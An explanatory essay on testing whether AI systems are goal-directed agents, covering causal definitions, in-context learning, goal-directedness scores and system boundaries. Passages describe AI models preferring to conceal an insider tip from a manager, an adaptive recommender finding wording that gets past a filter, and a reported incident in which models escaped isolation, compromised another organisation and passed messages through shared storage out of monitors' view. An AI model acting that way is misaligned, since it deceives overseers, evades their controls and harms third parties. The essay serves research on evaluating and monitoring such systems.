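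The result is safest to apply when the simpler model groups variables without leaving any out. In the full thermometer model, the workshop's way of building thermometers doesn't respond to anything, but the thermometer becomes a decision when the blueprint is left out of the model. The label still has some basis, because the designer does adapt to the customers. Finding no agent is harder to interpret, because the modeller may have left out the variable that would have shown the adaptation.

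## Is a trained network an agent, or only together with its training?

Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that made the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss this for a thermostat. Suppose it switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and someone replaces the heater with a device that cools. On a cold day the thermostat switches the device on, the room gets colder, and the device stays on. The thermostat follows the same rule even though the device now has the opposite effect, so by their definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would have made the thermostat switch it on above 20 degrees instead, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent.

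Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces. This is because engineers usually freeze the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input, when training ends. If the network's actions then start to have different effects, it goes on responding as before. Training it again in the changed world would produce a different policy.

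Roman Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical objects, and a thermostat combined with its designers is a strange sort of object. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they defend it as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That seems right as an explanation of why thermostats are good at keeping rooms warm, but it is less useful for predicting how well an existing thermostat will work with a new heater.

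### Three frozen policies

A critic on an online forum tested the verdict on three policies, all with frozen weights. One had trained in a row of three squares where the cheese was always on the left, and it had learned to always go left. If the experimenter permanently moves the cheese to the right, the policy still goes left. The critic agreed that this policy isn't an agent.

Another policy trained with the cheese always on the left, but it could see the squares and learned to head for the cheese. When the cheese moves to the right, this policy goes right. The critic was inclined to call it an agent, but it isn't one by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because its rule is still "go to where the cheese is" and only what it sees has changed. On ice that usually sent it the wrong way, it would keep heading for the cheese and missing it, like the wheeled machine that always follows the smell.

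The critic's last example was a language model (a network trained to continue text) that controls a character in a simulated world. When the experimenter weakens gravity, the model detects the change, reasons about it and moves the character differently, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from its context, the text it has received and produced so far.

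Suppose the character has to jump onto a platform 4 metres away. If it takes off at 45 degrees with speed v, it lands v²/g metres away, where g is the strength of gravity. When g is 10, the right speed is √40 ≈ 6.3 metres per second. The experimenter halves g, and the next jump lands 8 metres away. The model calculates from this that g is now 40/8 = 5, so the character next jumps at √20 ≈ 4.5 metres per second and reaches the platform.

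Whether the decision rule has changed depends on what one takes the rule to be:

- If the rule maps the whole context to a speed, it is the same as before: "work out g from the last jump, then pick the speed that covers the distance". Weaker gravity has changed what goes into the rule, so there is no decision here.
- If the rule maps only the distance to a speed, it has changed from "6.3 for 4 metres" to "4.5 for 4 metres". In-context learning is then the mechanism that sets the rule, and it responds to gravity.

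The critic suspected that the paper's verdict came from the first choice. When a frozen policy is considered on its own, its weights determine the rule and nothing can change them, but when its training is included, the training determines the rule. If one instead treats in-context learning as determining the rule, the language model can count as an agent without its training.

Kenton and colleagues have little reason to object to that description, since they treat the slot-machine player the same way, with each round's result shaping the rule for the next. But gravity has the same role here as ice did in the mouse example, and a response to gravity alone doesn't make the jump a decision. The experimenter would also have to move the prize to another platform and see whether the jumps change. That response to the prize's location would then have to disappear when the speed of a jump no longer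 affects where the character lands.

The cheese-seeing policy would fail the decision test even under a similar redescription, in which its eyesight sets the rule "go right". It would still set off towards the cheese if the experimenter carried it to the same square on every trial.

### Changing policy after a single event

Leventov thought it dangerous to ignore that reflective agents can switch policy after a single event. The language model switched policy after one overlong jump. If the whole session counts as one round, the character's landing position affects the rule for the next jump, and Algorithm 1 stops with an error.

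The modeller can avoid the error by treating each jump as a round and then averaging over the earlier jumps, as in the slot-machine derivation. But this hides how other agents can exploit such switches. Suppose a rival player writes "gravity has doubled" on a wall in the game. If the model acts on this message, its next jump will be far too strong. Averaging over earlier events removes the message from the graph. The rival's action then affects the rival's own utility only through the model's decision rule, so the algorithm would miss the rival for the same reason it missed the farmer with the bird.

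### Inherited agency and "proper agents"

When Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Tom Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the reflex shows an agentic decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. Everitt gave the same answer about an ant's decision to fight.

He contrasted such systems with what he called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described his thoughts on the subject as half-developed.

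One way to test the distinction is to change the world only after design, training or evolution is over. If the system still adapts, it is an agent on its own, without the process that produced it. The thermostat, the always-left policy and the cheese-seeing policy would fail this test. The jumping language model would pass if it also passed the two tests for a terminal edge.

There are probably many intermediate cases. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree: a person adapts to cold weather by putting on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts by intervening on mechanisms at different timescales, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the intervention. They also borrow Dennett's ranking of the ways agents adapt, which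 runs from evolution through experience and planning to learning from others. They put language models at this highest level because people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn so much from humans during training.

A language model's ability to adapt in use still comes largely from training. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a second layer of mechanisms, "mechanism nodes for mechanism nodes", could represent preferences about preferences. The same device would work here. Training would set how the model learns from its context, and that learning would set what the model does.

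### What current language models do

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers systems that solve new tasks without changing their weights, by using a record of their own observations and actions. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues gave language models a numerical reward after each answer, then asked again with all the earlier answers and rewards in the context. The answers improved as this record grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were optimising the reward.

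However, better answers don't prove that the reward caused the improvement. Kwon, Koh and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, make repeated attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks (*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, 2026). They compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards and flipped rewards, which gave the best attempts the lowest scores. The model improved by about the same amount in every condition, although it did slightly worse with flipped rewards on the programming problems.

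They then tested six small and medium-sized models on programming problems, giving each model a fixed set of five earlier attempts and changing only the rewards. True rewards beat all three alternatives (random rewards, flipped rewards and no earlier attempts) in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In a further experiment with Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of its programs that matched one of ten earlier attempts rose from 16.3% to 34.3% when it could see those attempts, even without any rewards. The share matching the worst attempt rose more than the share matching the best.

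Flipping the rewards is close to what Kenton and colleagues' method requires, because it changes the mechanism of a possible utility to test whether behaviour changes in response. Treated as that test, the result suggests that these models change their behaviour during use, but not in order to get the reward. But the models also had a description of each problem, so a model that was trying to write a working program would have good reason to ignore a score that contradicted what it could see from the description.

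Stronger models do adapt when the obstacle is in their environment. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that language models carry out by typing computer commands. Without telling the model, they changed something that a successful solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, but kept the goal the same. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 still succeeded 74.5% of the time after the change, down from 97.0%, while the average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

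These are large drops, but a policy that couldn't adapt would have done much worse. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution, and models rarely succeeded by avoiding the changed part. When the instructions mentioned the change, models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Noticing the change was often not the main difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

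The same paper has evidence that a model can learn this ability through training. A small model trained only on ordinary tasks solved 11.1% of the tasks with changed environments. When half of its training tasks had changed environments, it solved 27.6%, and its performance on ordinary tasks was almost the same.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further by not stating the goal. Players get unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out both what their actions do and what counts as winning. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

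That score came from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. With the same reasoning setting but only the notes it had saved, the model scored 62.7%. Both setups used the same weights, so how well the system adapts depends partly on the memory outside the network.

*EvoBelief* (2026) describes a system that builds such a memory deliberately. The language model is frozen, but the system keeps two records outside it. One holds facts about the current situation, which the system clears after each episode. The other holds what the system has learned about how the environment responds to actions, and it carries over to later episodes. The first record works like an observation, and the second helps set the decision rule.

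The strongest current systems therefore resemble the jumping language model much more than the policy that always goes left, if their memory counts as part of the system. There is less direct evidence that they would meet Kenton and colleagues' full definition. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* differ in their goals but also in many other ways, whereas their method changes one mechanism at a time. Neither the games nor the computer tasks include a decision test, in which the model's actions would stop having any effect.

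### Why it matters when a system adapts

A frozen policy can still do harm. A recommender that learned during training to make its users angry will keep doing so, which is why Kenton and colleagues say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system. But a frozen policy can't learn a new way to get the same result. If the company adds a filter that blocks certain words, a frozen recommender will keep choosing the blocked posts, while one that learns in use may discover which wording gets through.

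Tests before release are also less informative when a system keeps adapting in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that developers train, freeze, evaluate and then release, so users get the same system that evaluators tested. If the assistant kept learning from its users, training and deployment would become one continuous process.

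In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within a context, through an external store and through changes to the weights. The first two are already widely used. The paper recommends putting systems through long simulated periods of use and pausing the learning at intervals to measure how their behaviour has changed. This may not be enough, because small differences in experience could lead to very different behaviour later.

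The system's goals may also change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continually learning systems could do most of their learning on the job, where nobody has chosen their experiences with safety in mind. It compares them to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. When a model reconsidered its goals during a conversation, its conclusions used to be lost when the conversation ended. Lasting memory can preserve those conclusions, and shared memory can pass them to other copies of the model.

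*Your Agent May Misevolve* found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and that learning during use created risks even for agents built on leading models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro. If an agent stores what it learns in a text file, developers can read the file and delete a bad lesson, but finding the same lesson in a network's weights is much harder.

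## What can these methods show about AI systems in practice?

The AI examples in Kenton and colleagues' paper are thought experiments, and Tom Everitt values the method mainly as a way to clarify concepts. Still, a small version of the experiment would take few resources to run on a language model that uses software tools.

### Swapping two tools

Suppose a language-model agent has to get a parcel collected. It has two tools: "blue" sends a van to the harbour, and "red" sends it to the station. The agent knows what each tool does and that the parcel is at the harbour. As in the mouse example, three variables form a chain. The tool call affects where the van goes, which affects whether anyone collects the parcel.

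An experimenter swaps the tools' effects, so that the blue tool now sends the van to the station, and tells the agent about the change. The experimenter then counts how often the agent calls the blue tool in a few hundred fresh sessions, and compares this with how often it did so before the swap. An agent that picks tools for their effects will switch to the red tool.

A switch doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve, because the agent's goal might just be to get the van to the harbour. So the experimenter disconnects the parcel from the van by having a colleague collect the parcel on half of the days, wherever the van goes, and then repeats the swap. For the decision test, the experimenter instead disconnects the van from the tools, so that the van always goes to the harbour, and moves the parcel.

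| What the experimenter changes | Agent that wants the parcel | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the tools | Switches tool | It calls tools out of habit, or misunderstood the notice |
| Moves the parcel to the station | Switches tool | It isn't trying to get the parcel |
| Swaps the tools when the van can't affect the parcel | Doesn't switch | It cares where the van goes, or is reacting to the notice itself |
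| Moves the parcel when the tools can't affect the van | Doesn't switch | Its choice follows the parcel for some reason other than the tool's effect |

In the last two rows the agent has no reason to prefer either tool, so any change in the prompt might shift its choices. The experimenter therefore needs a control, such as a notice about the van's new number plate. With 200 sessions per condition and choices split about evenly, chance alone can produce a difference of around 10 percentage points. To count a switch as a new decision rule, the experimenter must also treat the notice as setting that rule, as with in-context learning.

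*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, moved through a grid one square at a time towards a goal. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. So the model seems to have fetched the key mostly because of the door.

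The key still had some influence on the model's moves. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key, although some would have gone that way by chance. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

This falls short of the full test in two ways. The model could see the whole grid, so the missing door was an observation and not a change in mechanism. The researchers also never disconnected the model's moves from their results.

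Small classifiers called probes, trained on the model's internal activity, recovered a rough map of the grid with approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Knowing the map is useful because the model can make a bad move either because its map is wrong or because it isn't pursuing the goal.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and doesn't require changing any mechanisms.

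To calculate it, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* first builds a range of model policies, from very bad at reaching the goal to very good. Each is as random as possible for its level of success. For a single decision, they have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d, given s)

where s is what the agent observes and d is an option. If β is 0, the policy picks at random. If β is large, it nearly always picks the best option, and if β is very negative, the worst. MEG is the score of the model policy that best predicts the actual behaviour:

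MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options.

This explains the score of 0.19 for the mouse that sees the cheese and heads for it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the mouse heads for the cheese under the model policy with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the score is the difference. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, because the model can predict its choices perfectly. Doubling both values would not change the score, because half the β would fit equally well.

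An analyst who doesn't know a system's goal can search over many possible utility functions and take the highest score. For example, the analyst might suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users' opinions but not know in which direction.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but there is a cliff along the top row, and on 30% of moves the wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 anywhere else. In the first experiment, the agent follows the best policy but makes some of its moves at random:

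| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score when the reward is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

These scores can exceed 0.69 because they add up over many decisions. Both fall almost to zero as the moves become more random, as they should. The large gap between the columns probably arises because the model policies make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward. This agent moves randomly just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, so the true reward fits its behavior poorly, and the search can find another reward that fits better.

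In the second experiment, the agent always makes the best move, and the goal covers more squares:

| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score when the reward is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The second stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so behaves as if only those squares were its goal. In the top row, the search scored lower than the true reward, though it should have scored at least as high. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best-fitting reward, so its scores are only lower bounds.

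MEG's main weakness is that it scores behaviour only under the conditions in which someone observed it. A wind-up toy that always rolls right gets the full 0.69 if the cheese is usually on the right, the same as a mouse that has learned to go right. The wheeled machine that follows the smell of cheese scores 0.69 on normal ice. It also scores 0.69 on reversed ice, where it consistently makes the worse choice, because MEG treats reliably missing a goal like reliably reaching it. (*Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions that one could make such scores negative.)

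MEG also can't distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that just wants the right-hand square. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a decision affects a goal only through some other variable, the behaviour scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. Kenton and colleagues' utility test distinguishes the two cases by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position.

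*Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests calculating MEG under interventions, which might distinguish real goals from accidental ones, but leaves this for future work. It also warns against scoring a language model on the text it produces, because with a flexible enough set of utility functions, any system that always responds in the same way appears perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs.

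### Stones, black holes and rocks

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge MEG with a series of odd cases. In the first, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random is optimal. They conclude that, under MEG's definition, an agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MEG gives the opposite result. When all policies have the same expected utility, the only model policy is the random one, which can't predict behaviour better than chance, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. That is true, but a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, which seems right when there is no cheese for the mouse to find.

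A stone that can't move also scores 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proofs in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* may already cover it. They are less sure about a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, because they think the answer depends on what counts as affecting the utility. But both directions have the same expected utility, so the score is 0 however one draws the causal arrows. The score could be higher only if the utility also depended on which way the mouse went.

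The rock that happens to block a pipe is a harder case, though it isn't one of theirs. Suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision with three options, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock has that size, so its "choice" is the single best option and it gets the maximum MEG score, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. MEG doesn't measure whether the rock would have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

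In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice choose at the same moment and each observes the other's choice, which creates a loop in the graph that MEG doesn't allow. If neither mouse can see the other's choice in time, the loop disappears, and an analyst can score one mouse by treating the other's behaviour as part of its surroundings. But the analyst can't tell from the score whether the first mouse is bluffing, because that depends on how the second would respond to a different strategy. This part of their objection seems right, and it matters for AI systems that interact with one another.

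They also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. However, they had to work across separately trained networks, which can store the same skill in different ways, whereas Arghal and colleagues' probes only had to work on one model.

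### Trying and being able

A system that fails to reach a goal may not be trying, or may not be able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the model's abilities − random performance)

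For example, a model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the model measures blocks imperfectly, the best it could average might be 17.2 cm, which is 2.2 cm better than random choice. If its towers actually average 16.1 cm, it gains only 1.1 cm, so its score is 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5. A model with limited abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

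The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks with simulated blocks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements with a typical error of 10%.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build the two towers, although the simulation replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserts distracting text from Wikipedia.
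- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers also tested the parts of each task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They ran every task and part 30 times for each number of blocks (three, four and five), then simulated what each model would achieve if it used these abilities fully.

Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially information gathering. They often took too few measurements, even though they could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current systems from these scores.

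This method takes the goal from the prompt and measures how hard the model works towards it, but doesn't test why. A mechanism test would be easy to add. The researchers could make the measurements return random numbers and tell the model they had done so. If the model was measuring in order to build a taller tower, it should stop measuring.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

How an agent responds to changes can also reveal what it knows about causes. Suppose an agent bets on which side some cheese is on, and wins 1 if it is correct. The cheese is on the right with probability q, which the agent knows and a researcher doesn't. The researcher announces that with probability r somebody will put the cheese on the left, and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − r)q, so an agent that bets well switches its bet from right to left when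 this falls to 0.5. If the agent switches at r = 4/9, the researcher can infer that q = 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

The researcher can look for causes in the same way. If the agent changes sides at one value of r when a lamp is red and at a different value when somebody forces the lamp to be green, the agent is treating the lamp as a cause of where the cheese goes.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a general version of this. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent's best responses to all such changes determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent's responses are slightly worse than optimal, one can still recover an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

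The result relies on strong assumptions:

- The researcher knows the agent's utility.
- The agent responds well to a very wide range of changes, affecting every variable in its environment.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and not by changing the environment.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows which change has happened, but Richens and Everitt point out that this only makes its task easier. An agent that handles changes without being told about them must therefore know at least as much as one that is told.

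They conclude that any agent this adaptable must have learned a causal model. This means its responses contain the same information as a causal model, not that a network stores one in a readable form.

The last assumption excludes even the mouse on the ice, because the mouse gets the cheese by changing its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this assumption and extend the result to some problems with several agents or a sequence of decisions. Their algorithm still relies on an "oracle" that supplies the agent's optimal policy after any change. Ceriscioli lists handling imperfect agents and finding efficient algorithms among the remaining problems.

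A language model is far from an oracle, and a wrong bet could come from a false belief or from poor reasoning. But false beliefs may be worth finding too. Ceriscioli suggests asking which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, which could help limit power-seeking. Someone who already knows a system's goal could use such results to predict what it would do in a new situation. Kenton and colleagues' method instead tries to find the goal.

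### Whose objective is it?

In the parcel example, the objective came from the prompt. If the agent passes every test, Kenton and colleagues' method classifies collecting the parcel as a utility, but this classification doesn't show whether the model has any such objective of its own.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines this problem in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played an automated trader called Alpha, which had traded on a secret tip and then had to say whether it had received one. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it answered.

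The models favoured concealment more when Alpha's manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. So whether a lie could mislead the manager affected their preference, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative wording.

Another experiment resembles the tool swap. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns, and varied whether concealing the tip saved Alpha's gains or lost them. If the models were pursuing this objective, it should have made them less willing to conceal the tip when concealment lost money. With positive wording, the objective increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment saved the gains and by 3 points when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.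 So the stated objective changed the models' behaviour, but they don't seem to have been pursuing it. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models scored below the required standard on checks of how well they had understood the payoffs.

Shkolnikov also compared giving the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip with telling them outright to hide it. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

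Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows that a deceptive objective belongs to the model, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. That standard may be impossible to meet, since everything a trained model does comes from its training and its inputs. It is more practical to ask which part of the system an objective depends on. Researchers could test this by removing the instruction and seeing whether the model still pursues the objective, or by keeping the instruction and replacing the model.

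The software around a model matters here too. Shkolnikov discusses an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and compromised another organisation's infrastructure. The prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the model, storing its progress and returning results until the task ended. If a system stops when researchers remove such software, its persistence came from the software. However, a model that continues without it doesn't necessarily have an objective, because a language model produces text until it generates a signal to stop.

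### Boundaries around AI systems

The boundary labels are easy to assign for a single language model. The text it receives is sensory, and the text it produces, including any tool calls, is active. These labels add little to what its developers already know.

The boundary can still be useful for comparing systems. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* calls two systems strongly equivalent if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics, and weakly equivalent if only the long-run statistics match. A developer could use this to check whether a cheaper model behaves like the one it would replace. But the result holds only for the environment in which the developer compares them. The mouse and the wheeled machine would be strongly equivalent on normal ice, although only the mouse would cope with reversed ice.

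Boundaries might help more when it is unclear what counts as one system. For example, a company might run fifty language model sessions that start and stop at different times, pass work to each other and share a file of notes. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can follow objects whose parts change, so it might identify groups of sessions that work as a unit. However, they tested it only on simulated physical systems, and it looks for the simplest division, which may not be the one that matters for safety.

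Grouping matters because a developer who monitors only the messages between sessions would miss an instruction that one session leaves in the shared file for another. In the incident Shkolnikov describes, the models exchanged messages through external storage.

Critch's leakage scores could help find such a channel. If the file's contents help predict a session's next action even when the developer knows the session's state and the messages it has received, influence is reaching the session by another route. The maximum score over time would be a better warning than the average, which could be tiny if sessions rarely open the file, even though a single note could redirect all of them.

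Finding a group doesn't show that it is pursuing anything, since a row of pendulums also has a boundary. To test whether it is, the developer would have to change what the group's output achieves and see whether the group adapts. The developer should let all the sessions adapt together, because testing each one with the others held fixed could hide the adaptation, as it did for the actor and critic.
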